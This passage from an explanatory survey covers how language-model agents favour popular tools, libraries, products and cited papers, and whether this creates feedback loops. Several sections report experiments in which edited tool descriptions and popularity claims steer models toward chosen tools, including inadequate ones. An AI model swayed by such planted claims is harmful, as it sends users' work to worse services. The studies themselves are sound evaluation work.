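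Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents took the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, most models still contacted only a few businesses, and the value customers got fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

A preference for quick answers could either strengthen or weaken a popular service's lead. A service with many users may be able to afford more servers and answer faster, which would win it still more users. But if heavy demand slows it down, the preference would help its smaller rivals.

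### Claims of popularity in a description

A provider can claim in its tool's description that the tool is popular. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such claims, along with other edits, in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. For each of 258 requests from a standard test of tool use, they gave the model two copies of the right tool, one with an edited description, and ran each pair in both orders. The table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited copy to correct uses of the original.

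| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective, and to be called whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Developed by Google | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Rewritten at greater length | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Trusted by over 10,000 users | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Trusted by over 10,000,000 users | 1.27 | 0.98 |
| Over 1,000 GitHub stars | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Over 100,000 GitHub stars | 1.16 | 0.99 |
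| With a usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Several edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Bare assertion influenced models' choices far more than claims about the number of users, which moved GPT-4.1 modestly and Qwen2.5-7B hardly at all. In a wider test with ten models, the reasoning model o4-mini was more responsive to these popularity claims. It correctly used the tool with 100,000 claimed users in 59% of cases and the original in 27%.

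The size of the number made almost no difference. Raising the claim from ten thousand users to ten million increased GPT-4.1's ratio from 1.25 to 1.27. That corresponds to an α of about 0.002, whereas with an α of 1, a thousandfold increase in popularity would multiply the odds by a thousand. The presence of a claim seems to have affected GPT-4.1's choices much more than the number in it. But only one of the two tools ever carried a number, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does when it can compare two numbers.

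More recent models also differ in how much they respond to popularity claims. Wang found that calling a tool popular among agent developers raised its share by 18 points with GPT-5.4 nano and 16 with GPT-5.4 mini. Superlatives such as "world-class" added 31 and 39 points, respectively. In the exploratory experiment, the popularity claim gave a tool only about a one-point advantage with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

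When two products are equivalent, even a weak preference can cause a large shift in a model's choices. To measure how strong the preference was, Buecheler and colleagues matched pairs of headphones on price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, added a one-sentence claim to one description, and raised that product's price in steps. The table gives the premium, in per cent, at which each model chose the two products equally often.

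| Model | A popular choice | Over 1,000 customers | Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | Number one, over 100,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.9 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.0 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.0 | 1.0 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| Jev | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

The model Jev outputs a probability for each option instead of text. A seventh model, Nova Micro, kept choosing the product with the two strongest claims even at more than double the price, but price generally had little effect on its choices. For coffee machines, GPT-4o's percentages were almost the same, at 1.1%, 1.8%, 15.0% and 21.4%.

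The stronger claims also contained the words "best-selling" and "#1", so the jump between the second and third claims does not show that models respond to the number of customers. Faghih and colleagues found that changing the number had almost no effect when the wording stayed the same.

The pricing results also show that a high choice rate can come from a weak preference. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the product with the "best-selling" claim in all 144 trials. It picked a product with a neutral factual sentence about as reliably, but abandoned that one when it was priced about 2% higher. A preference that weak hardly matters in shopping. But free, interchangeable tools have no price difference to offset it, so it could send nearly every call to one service.

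Bansal and colleagues tested cruder claims in their simulated market, where a business advertised 50,000 satisfied customers and a top rating. GPT-4o and two small open models paid such businesses more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the claims well.

### Review counts as a measure of α

A review count displayed by the shop is harder for a seller to invent, and it grows as buyers review what they buy, so it is closer to the popularity signal in the growth models. Allouah and colleagues used real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the positions and randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and badges, so none of these could reflect hidden differences in quality.

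Their statistical model makes the odds of choosing a product proportional to its number of reviews raised to a power. They estimated this power from nearly 4,000 choices by each AI model. The growth models follow the same rule, with uses in place of reviews, so the estimated power is a direct measurement of α.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α for number of reviews | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
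| Price increase that doubling the reviews offsets | 19% | 17% | 37% |
| Chance of selection after +0.1 stars, starting from 10% | 15.4% | 16.0% | 20.3% |

All three values are below 1. If agents made all the purchases and each purchase were equally likely to add a review, chance leads among equally good products would fade, but small differences in quality would lead to large differences in sales. By the formula for long-run shares, a product rated 0.1 stars higher than an otherwise identical rival would end up with 2.3 times the rival's sales under Claude Sonnet 4, 2.9 times under Gemini and about 24 times under GPT-4.1. This assumes that the measured effects hold far outside the experiment's range. A shop that also listed its best sellers first would add a position effect to the review effect, and the combined feedback could be stronger than α suggests.

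It also assumes that the model stays the same. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares in the mock shop changed substantially even though the products had not, and the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. An update like this can displace a leading product that would have kept its lead under a fixed choice rule.

Ratings also mattered more than the number of reviews in other tests. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve models, several of them small or dated, to choose among five invented hotels with randomly assigned features. A top rating raised a hotel's chance of recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, while a high number of reviews raised it by 8.3. People also give ratings more weight than the number of reviews. The models often left the number of reviews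 out of their stated reasons even though it had affected their choices.

A live record of what other agents are choosing may influence a model more strongly. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), all 13 models moved away from their independent judgment when they saw current recommendations, though reasoning models moved less than the others.

### When following the crowd makes sense

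Responding to popularity is not necessarily a mistake. Baig and colleagues point out that the number of reviews indicates how precisely a rating measures quality. Suppose hotels' true averages vary around 4.2 stars with a standard deviation of 0.3, and individual reviews of the same hotel vary with a standard deviation of 1. If two hotels both show 4.7 stars, the best estimate of the true average is 4.44 for one with ten reviews and 4.69 for one with a thousand, so a careful chooser should prefer the hotel with more reviews. If both show 3.9 stars, the estimates are 4.06 and 3.90, so the chooser should prefer the hotel with fewer reviews.

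That calculation uses the count only to measure precision. The count can also be evidence of quality, because earlier customers may have known something about the hotel, but its strength depends on how independently they chose. If 500 people each compared several weather services and picked A, their choices are good evidence for A. If 500 agents running on the same model installed A because its description suited that model, the count rises just as much but reflects one preference. The same is true if most of the agents copied the first few. In either case, an agent that treats each install as a separate endorsement will overrate A.

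An agent usually can't tell when tools are interchangeable. Following the count may be a sensible policy across all its choices, even if it concentrates use on a lucky service when the tools are equivalent. The first premise of the argument therefore does not require irrational agents.

Buecheler and colleagues also note that the price premiums they measured do not by themselves show that a model has an irrational bias, since a claim to be the best seller may carry information. Yet presentation alone can produce as large a premium. They described one product as kept by nine out of ten buyers and the other as returned by one in ten. The facts are the same, but GPT-4o would accept a 22.3% higher price for the first.

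A model's response to praise is clearly excessive when it leads the model to the wrong option. Wang combined the popularity claim with three other kinds of praise and attached them to tools that could not do the job because a numerical limit was too low, such as a tool that accepted at most 5 MB when the task involved a 300 MB file. The rate at which GPT-5.4 nano chose the inadequate tool rose from 16% to 51%, and GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. Because Wang tested the four kinds of praise together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from the popularity claim. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that lacked the required region or language.

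*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) finds a similar bias in multiple-choice questions, where 22 open models tended to pick popular wrong answers over less popular correct ones. It measures popularity from Wikipedia data. In questions designed as popularity traps, the correlation between being correct and choosing a popular option was as low as −0.89. Some of that may come from the design, because even random errors will produce a negative correlation when the wrong options are the popular ones.

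The evidence on products is less consistent. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found very limited evidence of popularity bias when six models recommended brands for a given category. The models often left out large, established brands, and they tended to recommend premium brands for cordless drills and hiking jackets.

The newest models may be better at ignoring luck, at least when one tool is visibly better. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested agents that had notes from an earlier run. When that run had used the better tool but failed, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse one, in about 256 answers under each of eight conditions. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 switched in up to 13 of 256. But the test measured how agents learn from a single outcome when one tool is better than the other. The newest models named in the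 tests of popularity claims and review counts are GPT-5.4 mini and nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

None of these experiments gave an agent two interchangeable tools with different download counts, the choice it faces on a skills leaderboard. The shopping results suggest that many models would favour the higher count, but skills.sh's instruction to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs could make agents respond to the count much more sharply than models do on their own. An agent that follows the rule strictly would always choose a skill with 1,100 installs over one with 900, whereas an agent with an α of 0.74 would do so only about 54% of the time.

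## Preferences learned in training: code libraries, services and cited sources

Preferences that a model learns in training can create a slower feedback loop than visible counts do. The model uses a common tool by default, people publish the code and articles it helps them write, and later models train on that material. Each cycle takes months. There is evidence for individual steps, but none of the studies below traces the whole loop, and most measure only a skewed preference at one point in time.

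### How the loop could concentrate use

Suppose two libraries work equally well, and A appears in 60% of the public code for some task and B in 40%. A model's temperature setting controls how random its output is. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these frequencies exactly will pick A 60% of the time. At temperature T, its chance of picking each library is proportional to that library's share raised to the power 1/T. This is the choice rule from the growth models, with α = 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, α is 2 and the model picks A 69% of the time.

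If models wrote all new code, and each model trained only on its predecessor's output, A's share would rise to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three generations. If human programmers wrote half of the new code and kept using A 60% of the time, A's share would level off at 75% of new code, with models choosing it 90% of the time. At a temperature of 1, A would stay near 60% in both cases, apart from random variation. Real models don't reproduce frequencies this neatly, because companies select their training data and then train the models further on other signals.

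### What extra exposure does

Blankenstein and colleagues tested the first link, from exposure to preference. They chose a language-identification service that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, picked only 0.6% of the time from five interchangeable services. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write roughly 1,200-word articles about this service, in styles such as blog notes, how-to guides and troubleshooting checklists. The articles had to mention the service often and repeat or paraphrase its description. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of this text and gave it the same requests again.

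The service's share rose to 12.2% after a third of the training, stayed there after two thirds, and ended at 12.8%. So a model can acquire a preference from text alone, but here the share levelled off below the 20% that an even split would give. More of the same text had little effect after the first third. Exposure tripled between then and the end of training, but the odds of selection rose by only about 6%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.05.

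The researchers compared the trained model with the original rather than with a copy trained on neutral text, so some of the increase may come from further training in general. The experiment includes a small-scale case of one model's output shaping another's choices. But the researchers decided which service the articles would promote, and Qwen3-8B's new choices never became training text for another model, so the experiment did not complete the feedback loop.

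### Libraries and programming languages

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. The reference solutions to 305 of these tasks did not use NumPy, a library for numerical work, yet the models imported it in their answers to 192 of the 305. The prompt told the models to use an external library, which may have encouraged this, but the models favoured the same libraries when the researchers varied the instruction.

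Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries. Twist and colleagues interpret this as a lack of diversity, but the reference solutions used only 34, so the tasks may not have required more.

Comparisons between rival libraries are stronger evidence. The models used pandas, a library for handling tables, in 58% of tasks. They never used Polars, which does similar work and was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast. For a new web server project, they used Flask in 88% of answers and the newer FastAPI in 9%. For distributed computing they most often used Dask, although Ray and Celery both had more stars and were growing faster. The models' defaults therefore don't simply follow current popularity. The amount of older code in the training data may explain some of these defaults, but Celery is older than Dask, so age doesn't explain all of them.

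Temperature may also matter. The four open models ran at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7, which would mean an α of 1.4 to 1.7 by the formula above. All four used Flask in every one of their 100 web server answers. The closed models ran at 1.0 and generally varied more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, used FastAPI in 48% of answers and Flask in 39%. The two groups differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.

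The preference for Python was stronger still. Twist and colleagues asked the models to start five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust, a fast language designed for memory safety. When the researchers asked which language would be best for each project, each model's top recommendation matched the language it had used most in only 7 of the 40 cases.

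Python's share of public code may not fully explain models' preference for it. Python became the language with the most GitHub contributors only in 2024, so Twist and colleagues suspect that companies favour it when assembling training data or in later stages of training. They warn of a feedback loop but didn't test for one.

Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, also found that models tend to use mature libraries. They gave six models 112 Python questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The median third-party library in the answers had 6,962 GitHub stars and was about eight years old. These figures alone don't show a bias, because people answering the same questions might choose equally old and popular libraries.

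Models may also make popular technologies more popular by working better with them. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had five models attempt 3,011 programming puzzles in each of nine languages and submitted all 135,495 programs to the puzzle site's automatic judge. The table shows the percentage that passed on the first attempt in four of the languages.

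| Model | Python | Rust | Erlang | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 71 | 24 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68 | 52 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 50 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42 | 24 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Turbo | 37 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Many programs in the rarer languages failed before they could run, including 94% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's Erlang programs, which did not compile. Qwen3-Turbo did 35 points worse in Rust than in Python, but DeepSeek-V3 did only 9 points worse, so better models may remove much of the disadvantage for moderately popular languages such as Rust. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

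Gu and colleagues also had coding assistants build 17 applications, such as a library management system, with six combinations of frameworks. The experimenter gave the assistants each error message but no other help. With established combinations such as React and Express, the assistants usually succeeded within three attempts. With SolidJS and Actix, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked.

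These success rates don't measure which technologies a model would choose. They do give developers and agents a sound reason to choose popular ones, as in Arthur's model of lock-in, because each adopter adds to the public code that makes models more reliable with that technology. But Gu and colleagues say it is still an open question how much AI adds to the advantages that popular languages already had. They also didn't measure whether better AI help changes what developers adopt.

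### What coding agents choose for new projects

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 100 open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", in four new projects. No request named a tool. With three models and three repeats, they collected 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 had a clear main choice. GitHub Actions, which can run a project's tests automatically, got 94% of the picks in its category, and the payment service Stripe got 91% in its category.

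Amplifying, which published Ong and Vikati's survey, repeated it with the newer Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that GitHub Actions got all 55 picks in its category and Stripe got all 21 in its own. But the hosting service Vercel fell from 77% to 50% of deployment picks, and shadcn/ui, a set of interface components, fell from 90% to 52%. The most common choice also differed between projects in 13 of the 20 categories. For example, Vercel got all 15 deployment picks in a project built with the Next.js framework, while Docker was the most common choice in the Python project.

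Amplifying sells toolmakers private versions of these tests and advice on getting models to pick their products, so it has a commercial interest in portraying coding agents as gatekeepers. In the February survey, Claude Code also read its own responses and identified the main choice in each.

A model may choose a tool almost every time for reasons other than its popularity. GitHub Actions is the convenient option for a project already on GitHub, and Stripe may simply be a good product. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a tool's quality from the effect of how often it appears in training data.

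Newer models favoured GitHub Actions and Stripe more than older models did, but favoured several other incumbents less, which suggests that training does not simply reinforce incumbents. In the Next.js project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the database library Prisma 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 always picked the newer Drizzle. These figures come from at most 15 answers per model. Redux, an established library for managing an application's state, got none of the 88 picks in its category, although it appeared 23 times in the responses.

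Ong and Vikati suggest that newer models choose newer tools because their training data is more recent. But Amplifying's July survey lists the same training cutoff, August 2025, for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so other changes in how Anthropic trained the models probably mattered too. A company can therefore change which tool its models choose by default between releases, which would break the loop for one tool and perhaps start it for another.

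Agents from different companies don't always choose the same services either. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex in 12 categories. Their most common choice was the same in seven, and in six of those it was to write custom code.

Some of the largest differences between Codex and Claude Code involved products that OpenAI or Anthropic owns. Codex chose Statsig, a feature-testing service that OpenAI had acquired, in 27% of 75 responses, and Claude Code never did. Claude Code chose Bun, a JavaScript toolkit that Anthropic had acquired, in 63% of 30 responses, compared with 13% for Codex. Amplifying notes that these are only correlations and that differences in documentation or training data could produce the same pattern. If ownership does influence the choices, it is a source of concentration unrelated to past popularity.

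### Agents in existing projects

An agent has the most freedom to choose libraries in new projects, because in existing ones earlier developers have already picked most of them. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 code changes proposed by five coding agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The agents imported at least one library in 29.5% of the changes but added a new dependency to the project in only 1.3%.

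The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, far more than the 32 to 39 per model in the earlier tests. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the changes came from 1,832 projects in four programming languages. Still, it shows that an agent working within a project doesn't keep choosing the same few dozen libraries. Many of the dependencies the agents added were tools for testing and development. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may add so few dependencies partly because they have trouble installing packages.

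These results weaken the argument's second premise, that agents' choices feed back into popularity, at least when popularity is measured by the number of projects that depend on a library. An agent that imports React, a library for building web interfaces, into a React project follows a choice someone else made, but it also adds to the public React code that later models may learn from. In this sample, 1,013 of the 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript changes imported React. If agents work on projects in proportion to how common each library already is, they add training examples in the same proportion, which is feedback with an α of 1. The training loop could therefore continue even where agents almost never choose a new tool.

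### Writing the code instead

An agent can also avoid depending on a popular service by writing the feature itself. In Amplifying's surveys, newer models did this more often.

| Model | Training data up to | Custom code, all categories (%) | Caching (%) | Monitoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.0 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8 | 27 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7 | 33 | 32 |
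| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5 | 46 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4 | 57 | 42 |

Caching means keeping recent results in memory so a program doesn't have to fetch or compute them again. Sonnet 4.5 usually chose Redis, a widely used data store. Fable 5 wrote its own cache in 16 of 28 cases and chose Redis in six.

The measured concentration in caching depends on how custom code is counted. Assuming the remaining six picks all went to one other product, the effective number is 2.4 if custom code is a single option and about 9 if each hand-written cache is a separate option. The second figure is a better measure of reliance on outside services, because no provider's outage could affect all 16 hand-written caches. It is less suitable for measuring the risk of shared coding errors, because one model could repeat the same mistake in all of them.

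Custom code also weakens the training feedback loop that favors commercial tools. A published project with a hand-written cache gives the next model an example of writing its own cache instead of using Redis.

Writing custom code has limits as a way out. Fable 5 named a particular vendor's product as a later replacement for 53 of its 163 custom builds, and it named Redis for all 16 caches. In those cases, the agent may only have postponed the dependency until the project grows. Sometimes it wrote the code for a practical reason, as when it explained that the database service Supabase needed an account and access keys that only the user could create. The most concentrated categories are also the hardest to replace with custom code. An agent can write a small cache in minutes, but it can't set up its own links to banks and card networks, so none of Fable 5's 21 payment picks was custom code.

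### Citations to scientific papers

Models that help write papers could create a similar loop through citations, and there is fairly good evidence that they favour papers that are already highly cited. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the citation sentences from 1,746 recent papers on language technology. They gave six models the surrounding sentences and asked each to write a replacement that cited the same number of real papers, so that the models' choices could be compared directly with the human authors' choices.

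For the same type of citation, the models chose papers with up to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers the authors chose. The gap was much smaller when the citing sentence criticised or contrasted with earlier work, and in those cases two models chose less-cited papers than the authors did.

Part of the gap could come from Liu and colleagues dropping references they couldn't find in a database, which were between 18% and 60% of those each model gave. A model is probably more likely to get the details of a famous paper right, so dropping unmatched references would make its choices look more popular than they were. This can't explain the whole gap, because DeepSeek-V3.2 had the fewest unmatched references and the largest gap.

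The models were also less likely than human authors to cite the author's own work or that of a direct collaborator (at most 1.6% of cases, compared with 7 to 10%). With AI-written citations, a little-known researcher may therefore be hurt less by being outside the author's circle but more by being little known.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited references from ten models. The references it could confirm had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. This comparison is weaker than Liu and colleagues', because people also cite papers that are better known than the typical one.

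Models can also concentrate their citations when nothing shows them which papers are popular. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 30 real papers at a time, drawn at random from a set of 120, and let them cite at most ten. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, changed the years and hid the journals and citation counts.

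The twelve most-cited papers got between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with 16% if it had chosen at random. The effective number of papers cited, meaning the number that would give the same concentration if all were cited equally, was 64 to 83, compared with about 110 for random choice. The models clearly favored some papers but were far from relying on a few hubs. Without the limit of ten citations, they cited most of the papers they were shown and had no measurable preference.

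The models largely agreed on which papers to favour, even when different companies had made them. Eight experts who did some of the same tasks showed no comparable shared preference, although one expert did much of the work. When Alemohammad and colleagues gave one of the models paraphrased titles and abstracts, its preferences hardly changed, so it was responding to content more than to wording. The models may have learned from training which kinds of papers get cited, or they may agree on what a citable paper looks like. If they learned it from training, past popularity still affects their choices even though the citation counts are hidden.

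The study then came closer to a feedback loop by having eight models each write 120 papers a round and adding those papers to the pool the models could cite in the next round. By the twelfth round, the original, human-written papers made up 8% of the pool but still got 16% of the citations, about twice what chance would predict. But papers that got more citations were no more likely to appear in later rounds, and nobody retrained the models on the new papers. Alemohammad and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a feedback loop from citation to exposure.

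### Sources in AI search

AI search engines spread their citations unevenly across websites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) asked four AI search engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) tracked citations in four commercial areas, including consumer electronics and telecommunications, from late January to late March 2026. Both measured the unevenness by calculating the Gini coefficient across the cited websites.

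| Search engine | *Synthetic Sources?* | *Don't Measure Once* |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Copilot | 0.49 | not tested |
| Google AI Mode | not tested | 0.78 |

Gemini and Perplexity each score more than 0.1 higher in the second study, which shows how much the result depends on the questions. Websites with only one or two citations also raise the Gini coefficient, much as unused services do in a registry. Neither set of figures includes human researchers or ordinary search engines answering the same questions, so the figures can't show that AI has made citations more concentrated.

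They don't show why certain websites lead, either. A website could get many citations because it is reliable, covers many topics, or already ranked highly in a conventional search index. A loop would form only if AI citations brought a website more readers or links, and these made later citations more likely. The eight weeks of *Don't Measure Once* might be long enough to detect an effect on search rankings, but they are too short to detect one that depends on training new models.

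## Inequality and unpredictability: the Music Lab experiment with people and with language models

We can observe only one history of a tool's downloads or a website's citations, so we can't tell how easily a different tool or website might have led instead. In 2004 three researchers got round this by running several copies of the same small music market at once. When people could see download counts, success became more unequal and harder to predict, although popularity tended to drift back towards the songs that people liked when they chose alone. Another group repeated the experiment with 13 language models in 2026. Most of the models followed the counts much more closely than people had, and their choices did not reliably drift back. It is less clear whether the same would happen with tools, because an agent can try a tool and see it fail.

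### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

Music Lab was a website that offered free songs by little-known bands. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports on 14,341 visitors, recruited mostly from a site popular with young Americans. Each visitor saw a menu of 48 songs. Visitors who clicked on a song heard it, rated it from one to five stars, and then decided whether to download it. On average, visitors listened to between three and four songs and downloaded just over one, but at least half downloaded nothing.

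The site randomly assigned visitors to separate worlds. In the independent world, about 1,400 people chose songs without seeing any download counts. In each of eight influence worlds, about 700 people could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and visitors didn't know that other worlds existed. Because every world had the same songs and a random sample of the same pool of visitors, any difference between worlds beyond sampling noise had to come from visitors influencing one another.

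Salganik and colleagues measure a song's intrinsic appeal, which they call quality, by its share of downloads in the independent world. That share reflects only the tastes of these particular visitors.

They ran this setup twice, with new visitors each time. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the influence worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. These two conditions are known as weak and strong influence.

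In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight influence worlds than in the independent world, and the difference was larger in the second experiment. In a later recalculation, the Gini coefficient was about 0.19 when people saw no download counts. It was 0.15 higher under weak influence and 0.31 higher under strong influence.

The comparison between the two experiments is weaker evidence than the comparison within each. The second experiment changed the layout as well as the order of the songs, and 74% of its participants were female, compared with 36% in the first. Salganik and colleagues doubt that the change in recruitment mattered much. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports similar results from a third experiment with 2,930 mostly adult participants, so the main findings don't depend on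 teenagers' tastes.

### A measure of unpredictability

The Gini coefficient can't show whether the same songs win in every world. For that, Salganik and his co-authors compared each song's share across worlds. If pⱼ(i) is song i's share in world j, then

uᵢ = the average of |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)| over all pairs of worlds j and k,

and overall unpredictability, U, is the average of uᵢ over all the songs. Eight worlds make 28 pairs.

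Two worlds with the five weather services are enough to show how it works.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in world 1 (per cent) | 50 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Share in world 2 (per cent) | 10 | 50 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Difference | 40 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

The differences add up to 90 points, so U is 90/5 = 18 points, or 0.18. The Gini coefficient and the effective number are the same in both worlds, so only U shows that B has replaced A.

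Two worlds will differ a little even if nobody influences anybody. To measure this baseline, the researchers randomly split the independent world in half 1,000 times, with each half about as large as an influence world, and averaged U between the halves. In both experiments, U was well above the baseline in the influence worlds, and it was higher under strong influence than under weak influence.

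With 48 songs, U is always small because the average share is only about 2%. Multiplying U by half the number of options gives the fraction of choices that would have to change to make a typical pair of worlds identical. This fraction is the total variation distance used earlier for tool choices, applied here to two worlds. In the weather example, it is 0.18 × 2.5, or 45%.

Under social influence, a song's success still depended partly on its appeal. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The most appealing songs had the least predictable share of downloads, since they had the most to gain from an early lead, while middling songs had the least predictable rank.

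The counts also seem to have mainly affected which songs visitors chose to play. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) separated that choice from the choice of which songs to download, and found that other people's downloads affected only what visitors played. Once visitors had heard a song, they judged it for themselves. An agent's tool search has a similar first stage, in which most of the options drop out before the agent examines them.

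How a site presents popularity also matters. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues report an experiment showing that social influence does not inherently make outcomes unpredictable, which is relevant to remedies.

### Turning the ranking upside down

If early luck mattered most, a false ranking should be able to create lasting hits. Salganik and Watts tested this in a follow-up published in 2008. They let real download counts build up in two worlds and then inverted them. The most popular song swapped counts and list positions with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on through 24 pairs.

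Van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the results in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* and found that the inversion had promoted the song with less intrinsic appeal in 20 of the 24 pairs. The false counts brought those songs extra downloads, but in all 20 pairs their advantage shrank during the rest of the experiment. Even the former top song recovered, although visitors now had to scroll to the end of the list to find it. In the second half of the period after the inversion, it beat the song that had taken its place by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

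Van de Rijt used the experiment's data, which are public on Salganik's *musiclab* page, to check whether self-correction had also happened without deception. For each of the 16 original influence worlds, van de Rijt split the downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the ranking of songs in each half with their ranking by intrinsic appeal. The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds. Under weak influence, the average rank correlation rose from about 0.63 to 0.77, close to the 0.79 that a same-sized sample of independent choices would have given. In the one exception, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that led in all the other worlds.

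This result is compatible with the unpredictability that Salganik and colleagues found. U measures how much a song's share varies between worlds, whereas van de Rijt looked at the order of the songs. A song can rank first in every world and still have twice as large a share in one world as in another. The growth models with α below 1 similarly predict that, in the long run, the best option leads by more than its quality justifies.

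### When an inferior option keeps its lead

An inferior option can keep its share of choices only if the next person picks it with a probability at least as high as that share. Van de Rijt applied this test to several older experiments and found that people almost always followed the crowd too weakly for an inferior option to keep its share. In Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another in length after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time when the others were unanimous, but only 9% when one person dissented. In a study of online petitions, showing more than a million earlier signatures instead of fewer than a hundred raised the chance of signing only from 62% to 67%.

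Most of these experiments ended too early to show where the choices would settle, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 online participants. Participants made seven choices between two options, such as two pieces of music or two candidates for president. In a control group, option A was the less popular choice in every pair, with 31% to 41% preferring it depending on the pair. The other participants saw counts that began with a false lead for A of about 93% to 7%. The first hundred of them chose A only about half the time, and B eventually took the lead in all seven cases.

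Those first hundred choices imply an α of roughly one third, after allowing for how quickly the false lead shrank. That is well below 1 and below the 0.42 to 0.74 that Allouah and colleagues measured for language models and review counts, though the tasks were quite different. The false lead was little more than a hundred invented votes, so it would have been a small part of the total after a few thousand real ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a modest false lead fades among people, but it doesn't show whether a lead built over millions of choices would fade too.

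The outcome changed when van de Rijt restricted what people could see. In this version, each participant saw only the options that two randomly picked predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the system recorded it automatically, so participants had a choice only when their predecessors had disagreed. Inferior options locked in for two of the seven questions.

The arithmetic explains why. Suppose A has a share s and wins a fraction p of the real choices. The chance that the next recorded choice is A is

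s² + 2s(1 − s)p,

and this is greater than s exactly when p is greater than ½. So whichever option wins more than half of the real comparisons will eventually take everything, even if it wins only 54% or 55% of them, as A did in the two cases that locked in. In the control group A had won 40% and 31% of the choices on those questions, so the restricted view alone would not have been enough. The visible counts had to push p above one half as well.

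An agent searching a registry is more like these participants than like Music Lab's visitors, who could scroll to any song. If a search engine returns tools roughly in proportion to past use, a count needs to sway only slightly more than half of the comparisons between them for the less appealing tool to win eventually.

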